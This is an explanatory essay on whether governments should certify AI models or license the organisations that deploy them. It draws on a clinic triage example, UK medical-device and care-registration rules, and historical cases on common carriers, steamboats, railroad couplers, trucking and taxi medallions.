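# Licensing AI Deployers or Certifying AI Models: Who Should Hold the Duty of Safety

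## What is the difference between certifying a model and licensing a deployer?

Governments control risky technology in two main ways. They can set a standard for a product and keep anything that falls short of it off the market, as they do with car brakes and pacemakers. Or they can restrict an activity to people and companies they have approved, as they do with passenger flights. Either approach could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The choice affects who holds the duty of safety, because the company that makes an AI product is often not the one that offers it to the public.

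An AI model, the trained core of a product such as ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a company has adjusted using data until the model gives useful answers. A model becomes part of an AI system once somebody adds software, instructions, tools and safeguards around it. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, for itself or for customers. Certifying models places the burden of proof mainly on developers, while licensing deployers places it on organisations such as hospitals, banks and employers. Some proposals would instead license developers, which is different from certifying their models.

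### What each kind of approval judges

Product certification is a finding by the maker or an outside body that a product meets a set standard. An operator licence permits a named person or company to carry on an activity, subject to conditions, and a regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence.

| | Product certification | Operator licence |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor judges | An artefact: a design, or copies of it | A person or organisation that carries on an activity |
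| When | Usually before sale, with some checks afterwards | Before the activity starts, and for as long as it goes on |
| Evidence | Test results, inspections, technical documents | Competence of staff, procedures, management, past conduct |
| What the regulator can take away | The product's place on the market | The holder's right to carry on the activity, whatever products it uses |

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a fairly standard sequence for certification. Someone writes a standard, and someone gathers evidence by testing samples, inspecting the product or auditing records. A reviewer weighs that evidence and issues a statement that the product conforms. Later checks on samples from factories and shops keep the statement valid. International standards reserve the word "certify"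 for independent bodies. A maker that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity, commonly called self-certification. Regulators generally accept such a declaration where a faulty product would do little harm, or where they have suitable penalties and can remove faulty products from the market.

A certificate is only as good as the standard behind it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, and so does not ensure electrical safety. Certifying only the AI model could leave a similar gap, since some of the safeguards that protect the public are in the software around the model.

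The word "certification" does not specify what was judged, either. Independent bodies also certify people, such as food safety workers who pass an examination, and organisations, such as companies whose quality management meets the international standard ISO 9001. An ISO 9001 certificate is based on how a company runs itself, but it is not a licence, because in most trades a company may operate without it.

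Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a licence is defined by exclusion, meaning nobody may do the licensed activity without one. A licence also carries responsibilities. When the English Parliament began to license alehouses in 1552 to curb "abuses and disorders", the licence came with expectations about how both the landlord and the drinkers behaved. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and it also sets technical standards for any device that emits a radio signal, even a Tickle Me Elmo doll. A radio station needs a licence, but a child playing with the doll doesn't, because the standard for the toy deals with the risk.

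### Why driving needs both

Most regimes combine the two. To put a car on the road, for example, the car has to meet a vehicle standard and its driver has to hold a licence. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) points out that these two approvals rest on different evidence. Vehicle regulators measure performance, such as braking, under well-defined conditions. Driving examiners test a person's knowledge of the rules and judgement of situations, assuming that someone who copes with a short test course will cope with roads in general.

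The vehicle standard depends on having a licensed driver. Ordinary cruise control holds a car at a fixed speed, and engineters can test how well it does so. The driver must continuously judge whether that speed is sensible, for example on a wet road in heavy traffic. The regulator can therefore approve the device without knowing the road it will be used on. A self-driving vehicle takes over the driver's judgement, so London and Danks argue that it would need approval as both vehicle and driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach, setting up certification for the vehicles and for their operators (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026).

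London and Danks also imagine a self-driving delivery truck that runs between a freight terminal and a few depots. If the same truck is given the job of reaching any address in a city, the regulator has, on their account, a new thing to assess, even though the truck's code has not changed. The same reasoning applies to general-purpose AI, since the same model may be used to draft office emails and to tell patients whether to go to hospital.

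### The supply chain, with a clinic at the end of it

Suppose a developer trains a model that can converse on almost any subject. A software firm adapts it into a triage assistant, which asks patients about their symptoms and recommends whether to rest at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. A clinic in England offers the assistant to its patients. Five parties now influence what happens.

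| Party | In the example | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing provider | Rents out the data centres that train and run the model | How much computing its customers use, but usually little about the purpose | Access to the hardware |
| Developer | Trains the general model | How it trained and tested the model, and many of the model's failings | Training data, built-in behaviour, terms of access |
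| Downstream developer | The software firm | The intended medical use and its own test results; the model largely through the developer's documents | Instructions, further training, filters, the screen the patient sees |
| Deployer | The clinic | Its patients, its staff, and what happens after the advice | Who gets the assistant, when a nurse steps in, when to switch it off |
| User | The patient | Their own symptoms and history | What they type, and whether they follow the advice |

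Nobody in this chain sees the whole of it. Reed and colleagues, a group at Queen Mary University of London whose work Microsoft funded, give three reasons why an organisation in the clinic's position may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way the parts interact, and so appear only in use. For instance, three facts might combine, none of them alarming alone: the developer has updated its model to give shorter answers, the software firm relied on the longer ones to draw out further symptoms, and this clinic's elderly patients don't mention chest pain unless asked.

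The names of the roles vary by source. Reed and colleagues call the software firm the deployer and the clinic the user, and the EU's AI Act has its own legal roles. One company can also hold several roles. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that a large technology company can be foundation model developer, system builder and deployer at once. A developer that offered its own chatbot to patients for triage would hold both the developer's role and the clinic's.

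### What a certificate and a licence would cover in the clinic

British law already has something close to both model certification and deployer licensing. Software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees. Makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance with the rules. For medium- and high-risk devices in Great Britain, an independent "Approved Body" reviews the clinical evidence, risk management, quality systems and instructions for use, according to MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025). The maker then registers the device before putting it on the market.

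How much of this applies to the triage assistant depends on what it tells the patient. Under MHRA's *Symptom checkers*, guidance on software for lay users, a program that only directs people to suitable care is unlikely to be a device. A program that identifies the more likely conditions may be one, normally in the lowest class. If it allows "direct diagnosis", it moves up a class, and for lay users an indicative diagnosis may be enough to move it up. In the United States, software that advises patients generally counts as a regulated device, according to the training organisation CITI Program, whereas some tools for clinicians do not.

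In each case the regulator judges the software firm's finished product for a stated purpose. A certificate for the underlying general model would be a separate approval. It could cover only what holds across the model's many uses, such as how readily the model invents facts, and could not establish that the assistant recognises a stroke.

On the licensing side, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England. Anyone who carries out a listed health activity there must register with it unless an exemption applies. A company may have to register if it uses AI, but not if it only supplies it, and the CQC's *Regulated activities* gives an example of each. A company that makes diagnoses with AI and returns them to a referrer who does not double-check them must register. A company that supplies AI to a hospital whose own clinical teams use it to make the diagnosis need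 not, though the software could be identical. Applicants must show that their services will be safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led, and almost none of that is a property of software.

Remote triage is on the list of activities. The Care Quality Commission's *Scope of registration* limits the category to urgent advice or triage from a body set up to provide it, and excludes remote consultations by an ordinary GP practice. A company whose whole business was online triage would therefore probably need this registration, while a GP practice that added the assistant to its existing services would be responsible for it under its other registrations. Each registration applies to a particular organisation on particular terms. In *Holistic Health Limited v Care Quality Commission* (2025), a company registered for this activity appealed to the Care Standards Tribunal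 after the CQC refused to vary its terms.

Each approval would miss things that the other might catch. An inspector at the clinic could find out whether nurses really read the assistant's recommendations, but would have little chance of spotting a fault in the model that shows up once in ten thousand conversations. Large-scale testing before release is better suited to finding such faults, but it can miss problems that develop in use. People tend to check a tool less when it proves consistently accurate, so human review may weaken over time and regulators should not treat it as a fixed safeguard, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, which came out of a scheme for trying out AI devices with the regulator. The behaviour of products built on language models can also shift significantly after approval. Teichmann worries that if all the obligations fell on the makers, deployers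 might use AI recklessly because somebody else had certified it.

British policy is moving towards linking the two more closely. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations that cover clinical practice and organisational governance as well as devices, and the government has accepted them. One recommendation is to let AI products that change over time enter the market in stages. The health technology news site HTN reports that early use could be through healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra controls while evidence is gathered. Permission to use a product would then depend partly on who was using it.

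### Permission, duty and liability

Arguments over who should be responsible for AI often confuse advance permission, a continuing duty of conduct, and liability. Permission determines who may start, the duty governs how they must behave once they have started, and liability determines who pays or is punished when something goes wrong. For the clinic, registration with the CQC is a permission, monitoring the assistant's advice is a duty, and a damages claim by a patient whose heart attack the assistant missed is a matter of liability.

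A law can impose any of these without the others. UK financial firms need authorisation before they start business, whereas a company that handles personal data needs no licence but has legal duties from the first day. Those duties can be strict. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected frauds. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, holding that whoever deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it. Certification can also carry continuing duties. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their products in use, reporting serious incidents and correcting faults.

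Neither kind of approval settles who compensates a patient who is harmed. The international vocabulary for certification, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, notes that a statement of conformity does not of itself provide "contractual or other legal guarantees". Fines do not go to the person harmed. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the patient cannot sue the assistant, and any liability has to fall on a person or an organisation. It is unclear which one, and members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare called this uncertainty a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

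### Why "license the AI company" is ambiguous

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the US Congress to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The "effort" could be training a powerful model, releasing one, running a service on top of one, or using that service in a clinic. Wheeler takes Altman to mean the developers of the largest models, which is the natural reading. But "AI company" ordinarily also covers the software firm that runs the service, and OpenAI is both a developer and, through ChatGPT, a deployer to the public.

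Licensing a model's developer would let a regulator stop it from training or releasing models, but would give the regulator no power over how a clinic using the model staffs its triage service. Licensing the clinic would let the regulator set conditions on that staffing, but not stop the developer from training or releasing models. Licensing deployers would also require many more licences, since one model may serve thousands of organisations.

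Altman's threshold also makes a licence harder to distinguish from a certificate, because a "scale of capabilities" is a property of a model, not of a company. If an agency granted a company a licence only when its model passed set tests, and suspended the licence when the next model failed them, the agency would be judging the model even though the company held the licence.

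## Why did the law put safety duties on common carriers?

English and American law placed most of the duty of safety on the railroads that ran the trains, even though they bought many of their locomotives from outside manufacturers. A railroad was a common carrier, a business that offers to carry goods or passengers for anyone who pays. Its position was roughly that of an AI deployer, since it put equipment to use for customers who could neither inspect nor control it. Judges created the first of these duties by making carriers pay for losses. Statutes that set equipment standards or required licences came later.

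### Paying for lost goods without being at fault

The classic statement of the rule comes from *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), a case about a man who spilled some of the brandy he was moving as a favour. He was not a common carrier, but Chief Justice Holt also set out the duties of others who take charge of people's property. Holt said that a carrier who served the public for pay was liable for every loss except those caused by acts of God or the king's enemies.

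Judges read the exceptions narrowly. The king's enemies were hostile foreign powers, so a carrier had to pay even if armed robbers took the goods. An act of God was a natural event such as a lightning strike. In Dale v Hall (1750), a rat gnawed a hole in a boat that had been watertight at loading, and the boatman had to pay for the cargo. In Forward v Pittard (1785), a fire destroyed a load of hops. The jury found no negligence, but Lord Mansfield held the carrier liable because a carrier was "in the nature of an insurer" and lightning had not started the fire.

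Later judges softened the rule a little. In *Nugent v Smith* (1876), a mare died after a rough sea passage, partly from the weather and partly from her own panicked struggling. The carrier was not liable because no reasonable precaution could have saved her, and he did not have to prove that saving her was absolutely impossible.

American law came to recognise three more exceptions, for the shipper's own acts, the acts of public authorities, and the nature of the goods themselves. Congress wrote the rule into federal law in 1906, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Elmore & Stahl* (1964) shows how strict it remained. A railroad carried 640 crates of honeydew melons from Texas to Chicago. The jury found that the melons were sound when they left and damaged when they arrived, and that the railroad had not been negligent. But the jury did not find that the damage came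 from the nature of the melons, so the railroad had to pay. To avoid liability, it had to prove both that it was not negligent and that one of the exceptions explained the damage.

### The judges' reasons

Holt and Mansfield worried that a carrier could collude with thieves, arranging for them to "rob" him and then sharing the proceeds, and that the distant owner of the goods would have little hope of proving it. Mansfield also wanted to spare the courts from inquiring into "circumstances impossible to be unravelled". By 1873, in *Railroad Company v. Lockwood*, the U.S. Supreme Court thought collusion had become a smaller danger because society was more orderly and the courts were better.

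The argument that carriers are best placed to know what happened to the goods lasted longer. In the melon case, the railroad objected that a fruit shipper knows more about fruit than a railroad does. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a carrier can check the goods when it accepts them, and that afterwards nobody else can learn what damaged them. Two justices dissented, partly because the shipper had chosen a cheaper rate with limited liability when it could have paid 10% more for full liability.

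*Lockwood* also justified the duty by incentives, since carriers that must pay for losses have the strongest motive to be careful. A drover travelling with his cattle was hurt on a train after signing away his right to claim for the railroad's negligence. He could have kept that right only by paying about three times the usual freight charge, which no drover could afford. The court held the waiver void, describing the customer as "only one individual of a million" who had no real power to bargain. The railroad's lawyers argued that a carrier should at least be able to disclaim the negligence of employees it could not watch. The court rejected this because a corporation can act only through its employees.

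In 1842, a Massachusetts court said the rule rests on "throwing the risk upon those who can best guard against it", as quoted in the Transportation Research Board's (2019) legal survey of public transit. Economists later developed this idea into a theory of who should bear a legal duty.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, doubted that any of these reasons explained the rule. *The Bailee at Common Law* (1881), his lecture on people who hold goods for others, traced it to early Germanic law. Only the person who had possession of stolen cattle could pursue the thief, so that person had to make good the owner's loss. The liability survived long after owners gained the right to sue thieves, and judges gave new reasons for it. Holmes's sharper objection was that those reasons applied equally to warehouse keepers, who can collude with thieves as easily as carriers can and whose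 customers know just as little about what happened. Yet the law did not make grain elevators or deposit vaults insurers of what they stored.

Holmes may well be right about the history, but the argument from knowledge does not depend on it. If anything, his objection is a reason to apply the argument more widely, to anyone who has sole control of something and sole access to the facts. This makes the AI deployer a less obvious choice to hold the duty of safety than the carrier was, because a deployer like the triage clinic may not be able to find out why its system failed. The melon shipper's carrier had both the goods and the facts, so the shipper had to deal with only one party.

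### A different duty towards passengers

Carriers owed passengers a very high degree of care, but they never insured passengers as they insured goods. Courts usually explained the difference by control, since a carrier can lock up a parcel but not a person. The Transportation Research Board found that courts and statutes call the care owed to passengers "highest", "utmost" or "extraordinary", but agree that the carrier does not guarantee the passenger's safety.

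In *Lockwood* the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that carriers using the "powerful but dangerous agency of steam" must take the greatest possible care. Yet in the English case of *Readhead v Midland Railway* (1869), a passenger injured when a carriage wheel broke lost the case because no careful inspection would have revealed the flaw in the metal. If the broken wheel had damaged goods instead, the railway would probably have had to pay. Even a very high duty of care can leave the customer bearing the loss from a manufacturer's hidden defect, unless the customer has a claim against the manufacturer.

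New York has since dropped the special rule for passengers. In 1989 a seat on a Manhattan bus collapsed under a man, badly hurting his back. He had no evidence that the Transit Authority knew of the fault, but a record showed repairs 11 days earlier to what he said was the same seat, and he argued that a proper inspection would have found the problem. The judge told the jury that the authority owed "the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight can suggest", and the jury found for the passenger. The state's highest court ordered a new trial. Judge Levine (1998) held in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* that a carrier owes reasonable care under the circumstances, as anyone else does.

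Levine gave several reasons. The high standard had spread when early railroads were injuring many people, but technology and close government regulation had since made public transport at least as safe as private travel. Reasonable care is also a flexible standard, so a jury can still expect more of someone who runs a dangerous machine, or whose customers depend on them completely. The old rule had also produced odd results in New York, where it covered defects in the track and equipment but not careless driving, and did not extend to station platforms.

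The change probably matters less than it sounds, because juries can still consider everything that justified the old rule. But it can affect a verdict, as in 2007, when the New York Court of Appeals applied the newer standard in a case against a bus company and overturned the passenger's award. Other places have kept the older wording, including California, whose civil code still requires "utmost care and diligence" from anyone who carries people for reward.

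### Serving everyone is a separate duty

Common carriers also had to serve anyone who asked. English law imposed this duty on many trades that served the public. Holmes notes, for example, that a customer could sue a blacksmith who refused a reasonable request to shoe a horse. In *Hannibal Railroad v. Swift* (1870), the U.S. Supreme Court based carriers' obligations on the public nature of their work, not on any contract. The Court accepted that a railroad might have reasonable grounds for refusing a passenger or goods, but required the railroad to say so at the time. Rules on fair rates came from the same concern that customers had no alternative, and Congress wrote them into statute for railroads in 1887.

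Duties to serve every customer and charge fair prices do not by themselves make anyone safer. A carrier can charge everyone fairly and still have train collisions, and having to accept every customer may conflict with safety if some loads are dangerous. Lawmakers could therefore apply carrier law's safety duties to AI companies without requiring them to serve everyone. The difference between economic and safety duties also matters when reading the history of licensing, because some transport licences mainly regulated prices and competition.

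### Steamboats: inspecting the boiler and licensing the engineer

Liability did not stop steamboats from exploding. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati with more than three hundred passengers aboard, of whom 117 survived, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The article blames a complete lack of regulation and powerful machinery in the hands of men who did not fully understand it.

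That July the U.S. Congress passed a law requiring inspection certificates for steamboats. An owner without one could lose the boat's licence. Owners also had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", and those who did not were liable for damage to passengers' property in an explosion. The law treated the explosion itself as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, which moved the burden of proof to the owner, much as the rule on lost goods did.

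Inspections were the weak part of the 1838 law. It did not say how strong a boiler had to be or how an inspector should test it, and it did not require engineers to pass an examination of their skill. Explosions continued. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, counts seven in the eight months before the next law, with more than seven hundred deaths.

The 1852 Act was far more specific. Inspectors had to test boilers by filling them with water under pressure, and a passenger boat could not get its papers until it met the Act's requirements, which also covered fire precautions. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors, and local inspectors certified the vessels and licensed the engineers and pilots. A boat therefore needed both an approved boiler and approved people to run it.

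A year later, an engineer complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* (1853) that the supervising inspectors in two districts reputedly could not stop a steamboat's engines. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the introduction of the Evans safety guard, a new safety device, as a failure, even though the law brought radical changes overall.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and river traffic, found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. But it also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, per person and per mile travelled. The study suggests that federal research into boilers may have done more good than the rules. Its findings give some support to the view that a precise test backed by competent inspectors works better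 than a vague one. They cannot show whether the boiler tests or the licences mattered more, because Congress introduced both at once.

### Railroad couplers: a product standard that bound the operator

Carriers' special duties protected customers but not workers. An injured railroad engineer lost the 1842 Massachusetts case about placing risk on those who can best guard against it. The court held that an employee accepted the ordinary risks of the job, including the carelessness of fellow workers.

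Joining railroad cars was among the worst of those risks. Under the old link-and-pin system, a brakeman stood between two cars and guided an iron link into place as they met. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated the railroads, counted 433 workers killed and 11,277 injured while coupling or uncoupling cars in the year to June 1893.

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that joined automatically on impact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. It also required brakes that the engineer could control from the locomotive. Congress imposed these equipment standards on the railroads rather than on the makers of couplers. A railroad that used cars that didn't meet them broke the law and faced a fine of $100 for each violation.

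In 1900 a brakeman named Johnson was told to couple a locomotive to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the designs were different and would not lock together, so he went between the vehicles and lost his hand. The railroad argued that each vehicle met the standard, but the Supreme Court held in Johnson v. Southern Pacific (1904) that the couplers had to work with each other. Two manufacturers could each have sold a sound product, and only the railroad could notice that the products did not match. AI systems assembled from several companies' components can fail in a similar way.

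By 1902 deaths from coupling had fallen by more than half and injuries by about three quarters, although the railroads employed many more people. The link between the new couplers and these accidents is about as direct as such evidence gets, but the law was not responsible for the whole decline. The railroads' own engineers had adopted a standard automatic coupler in 1887, and some companies were already fitting it. Casualties also dropped steeply in 1894, years before the deadline for compliance, when a depression had cut traffic. Coupling was also only one of the ways railroad workers were killed, so the figures are weak evidence about railroad safety as a whole.

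### Trucking: when permission was mostly about competition

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) authority over trucking between states. A new common carrier had to show that it was "fit, willing and able" and that the public needed its service. Existing truckers could object, and often did, so the operating licence combined a test of fitness with protection from competition. The ICC also regulated rates and, under a separate power, could set rules on drivers' hours and vehicle safety.

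Congress removed much of that protection in 1980. The number of carriers with ICC authority more than doubled within a decade, and critics predicted that new firms with thin profits would neglect maintenance and push their drivers too hard.

National figures did not show that trucking deregulation made the roads more dangerous. The rate of fatal crashes involving large trucks, per mile driven, fell by more than half between 1980 and the late 1990s. In *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety* (1991), Thomas Traynor and Patrick McCarthy looked at crashes in California and found no sign that deregulation had increased the danger. But the death rate for all road traffic fell by about as much over the same period, while Congress paid for more roadside inspections and, in 1986, set national standards for truck drivers' licences. These improvements may have hidden some harmful effect of deregulation.

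Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara compared carriers by age in the late 1980s and found higher accident rates among new entrants. Pay may also affect safety. When the large carrier J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' wages by more than a third in 1997, its crash rate fell sharply, though it also began hiring more experienced drivers, which may explain part of the drop. On balance, the evidence suggests that limiting the number of truckers was not what kept trucking safe. This evidence is much less useful for judging the value of checking whether a trucker is fit to operate.

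A carrier with a bad safety record, or one that regulators have shut down, can evade those checks by registering under a new name and starting with a clean history. Officials call such firms chameleon carriers. In August 2008 a bus crashed near Sherman, Texas, after a front tyre failed, killing 17 people. Some weeks earlier, federal regulators had ordered the owner's company, Angel Tours, to stop operating, and he had carried on under the name Iguala BusMex.

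The US Government Accountability Office (2012), in *Motor Carrier Safety*, searched registration records for new applicants that resembled older carriers with a motive to evade regulators. It found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. About 18% of these suspect applicants were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Matching records do not prove that an applicant is an old carrier under a new name, but the difference in crash rates is hard to dismiss. At the time, regulators screened only new bus companies and household movers for this kind of evasion, so about 98% of applicants were not checked for it.

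A trucking company can change its name, address and registered officers by filing some paperwork, but a truck keeps the identification number its maker gave it, whoever owns it. A regulator that licenses operators therefore has to track the people and equipment behind each licence. Otherwise, the power to withdraw licences will do little to stop the operators most likely to lose them.

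## Did taxi medallions make passengers safer?

There is little evidence that taxi medallions made passengers safer. A medallion is a transferable taxi licence that a city issues in limited numbers. Taxi regulators kept fitness checks separate from the limit on numbers more often than the old trucking regulators did, which makes the effect of the limit easier to see.

### The Haas Act

During the Depression, many unemployed Americans rented cars and drove them as taxis, and revenue per cab fell. The number of cabs in New York peaked at 21,000 in 1931. After several official inquiries, the city's Board of Aldermen passed the Haas Act in 1937. The aldermen declared that unlimited competition caused needless congestion, long hours and poor pay for drivers, and "peril and injury".

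The Act entitled owners of working cabs to renew their licences every year. The police department could issue more licences only if it found, after a public hearing, that "public convenience, welfare and necessity" required them. That April the city refused a man's application to license his taxi. He sued and lost. The New York Supreme Court (1937) agreed that many cabs competing for passengers on crowded streets endangered lives. But the judge presumed the law was reasonable, so the ruling is not evidence that the cap prevented accidents.

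The city never used its power under the Act to add licences. It also did not reissue the licences of owners who left the trade, and the number of cabs fell from 13,555 in 1937 to 11,787, where it stayed for about half a century. In *Villain or Bogeyman?*, a 1996 defence of the system, Schaller and Gilbert stress that owners could sell their licences to any buyer the city approved.

The medallion is an aluminium plate, bolted to the hood of a cab, that gives its owner the right to operate one taxi. By the 1990s, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) also licensed the drivers and inspected every cab three times a year. Those two checks dealt directly with safety, and the city could have applied them to any number of cabs.

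### How a cap turns into an asset price

Suppose a city sets taxi fares and licenses fewer cabs than would otherwise operate. Each cab spends less time empty, so its fares exceed the cost of running it, including the driver's pay. Normally new cabs would enter until this surplus disappeared. The cap keeps them out, and the licence holder can collect the surplus by leasing the licence to a driver.

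In San Francisco, drivers were paying $1,900 a month for the right to operate in 2006, or $22,800 a year. If an investor wants a return of 8%, an income of $22,800 a year for ever is worth:

$22,800 ÷ 0.08 = $285,000

The OECD's *Taxi Services Regulation and Competition* (2007), a paper by the United States delegation, counts only 30 years of this income and still arrives at more than $250,000. Expectations matter a great deal too. If buyers think lease income will grow by 3% a year, they subtract that from the 8%:

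$22,800 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $456,000

These sums leave out the owner's costs, such as insurance. If the city instead gave a licence to every qualified applicant, drivers would have no reason to lease one, and a licence would be worth roughly what it cost to apply.

Borrowing also helped push prices up. After New York raised taxi fares in 1987, the price of an individual medallion rose from $100,000 to $125,000. Schaller and Gilbert calculate that a new buyer's monthly payment stayed at $1,490 because lenders extended their loans from seven years to ten. They offer this as evidence that higher prices did not hurt drivers. But buyers also took on larger debts, secured by medallions whose value depended on the cap.

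### The 2014 auction and the collapse

In February 2014 New York auctioned 168 new medallions for wheelchair-accessible taxis. The city received 297 bids, and the winning bids ranged from $805,201.97 to $965,000 and averaged about $864,000 (TLC, 2014). One winner, a driver who had emigrated from Bangladesh, bought a medallion with a partner for $910,013 and expected it to help pay for his retirement. The next month most individual medallions sold for about $1 million (City of New York, *March 2014 Medallion Transfers*, 2014).

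That year the ride-hailing company Uber expanded its New York fleet from 7,000 cars to 16,000, none of which needed a medallion. By December, 58 bidders had backed out of purchases from the city's recent auctions (Wyman, *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber*, 2017). In November 2015 some owners told a court that the market was "frozen". *The new normal for taxi medallion prices* (Flamm, 2018) reported sales below $200,000, and the average price fell to $79,106 in May 2021 (Chauffeur Driven, *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*). Prices had recovered a little by February 2025, when the head of the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission put the range at $90,000 to $200,000 (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025).

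Owners who had borrowed near the peak still owed the money. Some drivers went on hunger strike until they won a promise of lower monthly payments. THE CITY reported that lenders foreclosed on 253 medallions in three months, even with a city relief programme. The City of New York reports more than $472 million in debt forgiveness under its expanded programme since March 2021.

The cap on medallions stayed in place as their price collapsed, but it no longer protected taxis from most of their competition. The price had reflected that protection, so it is very weak evidence of whether the cabs were safe. The debts may even have made the cabs less safe, since an owner with a large loan has reason to drive longer hours and put off repairs.

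### Hidden faults and harm to other people

The best arguments for regulating taxi safety apply to each cab, however many cabs there are. In *An Economic Analysis of Taxicab Regulation*, a 1984 staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Frankena and Pautler accept that passengers cannot easily judge some aspects of a taxi. A passenger can see a dirty seat but cannot inspect the brakes or check the insurance. Vehicle standards and compulsory insurance address this problem, but limiting the number of cabs does not, because passengers know no more about a cab's brakes when there are fewer cabs.

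Taxis can also injure pedestrians and people in other cars, who did not choose the cab. This also justifies rules on drivers and vehicles. Frankena and Pautler cite earlier research that taxis had no more accidents per mile than other cars, so they see no general case for special standards. But they think stricter enforcement might be worthwhile, because a taxi covers more miles in a year than other cars.

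A cap could still reduce accidents by reducing the miles taxis drive. But people who cannot find a taxi may travel in another car. Many poor and minority neighbourhoods relied on unlicensed cabs even in cities with caps, and such cabs can operate without the checks that make licensed ones safer.

Some defenders of caps argue that protected profits let owners buy better cars and hire better drivers. Frankena and Pautler reply that owners would compete only on what customers notice, and the faults that most need regulation are hidden. High medallion prices are also a sign that owners kept much of the extra profit, because buyers would have had much less reason to pay for a medallion if owners had spent it all on better service.

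### What happened when cities lifted their caps

Around 1980 some American cities opened their taxi trades to newcomers. A survey of 103 cities found that 16 had substantially relaxed entry rules within five years. Seattle's cap, which dated from 1930, allowed one taxi for every 2,500 residents. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, traces the cap to a campaign by the transit union against competition with buses and trolleys. Seattle removed the cap in 1979 and tightened its rules on safety and driver qualifications at the same time, so it did not treat the cap as a substitute for those rules.

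Results for vehicle quality were mixed. In Oakland and Berkeley the average cab became newer, and new firms spent more on maintenance than established ones. Reports from Seattle, San Diego, Indianapolis and Fresno described older or worse vehicles. Indianapolis also found it harder to enforce its insurance and driver rules because it had more independent owners. Frankena and Pautler argue that cities could fix such problems with better vehicle and driver rules, but enforcing those rules costs money, and more licence holders mean more inspections.

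Service improved in some places. San Diego's cab fleet grew by half in two years, and the average wait for a cab ordered by phone fell from ten minutes to eight. The main problems were at airports, where drivers waited in long queues, charged high fares, refused short trips and argued with one another. Passengers were expected to take the first cab in line, so a driver who cut fares gained little.

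Fares generally went up when cities opened entry, but many cities had put off increases for years beforehand. Frankena and Pautler found evidence that phone-ordered cabs in Seattle became cheaper than they would otherwise have been, but Roger Teal and Mary Berglund, who studied the same period, concluded that fares had generally risen without better service. In a later paper for the OECD, the US delegation found no clear benefit to fares and noted a lack of good data from before and after the changes.

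The evidence on accidents is weaker still. Frankena and Pautler compared cities on fares, waiting times, vehicle quality and administrative costs, but not on crash rates, so their review cannot show whether opening the market to new taxis made them somewhat more or less dangerous. It does suggest that the quality of a city's cabs depended on more than how many it allowed.

Seattle later reversed course and stopped issuing new licences in 1984. By 1996, hotels and other tourist businesses were complaining about independent drivers who gave poor service and were hard to hold to account. In 1997 the city required every cab to join a licensed association of at least 15 cabs, which faced penalties when its drivers broke the rules. The penalties gave each association a reason to supervise its members, which a cap on the number of cabs does not do.

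### Evidence from other countries

Finland offers a better test of fares, though not of accidents. It introduced local quotas for taxis in 1937, the year of the Haas Act, with passenger safety as one of the main stated aims. In 2018 it abolished the national limit on fares and the quotas, so anyone who met the legal criteria could get a licence, but it tightened background checks. The island region of Åland kept the old system, so Jääskeläinen, Leppälä and Väättänen (2023) could compare it with the rest of the country in *Effects of Taxi Market Deregulation*.

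After Finland ended its taxi quotas, the fares passengers actually paid fell by an estimated 28% in large regions, where many new firms entered and people could compare prices on their phones. Fares rose by an estimated 4% to 23% in small and medium-sized regions, where few firms entered. Finland later added a licensing exam and required operators to register as companies, but it did not bring back the quotas.

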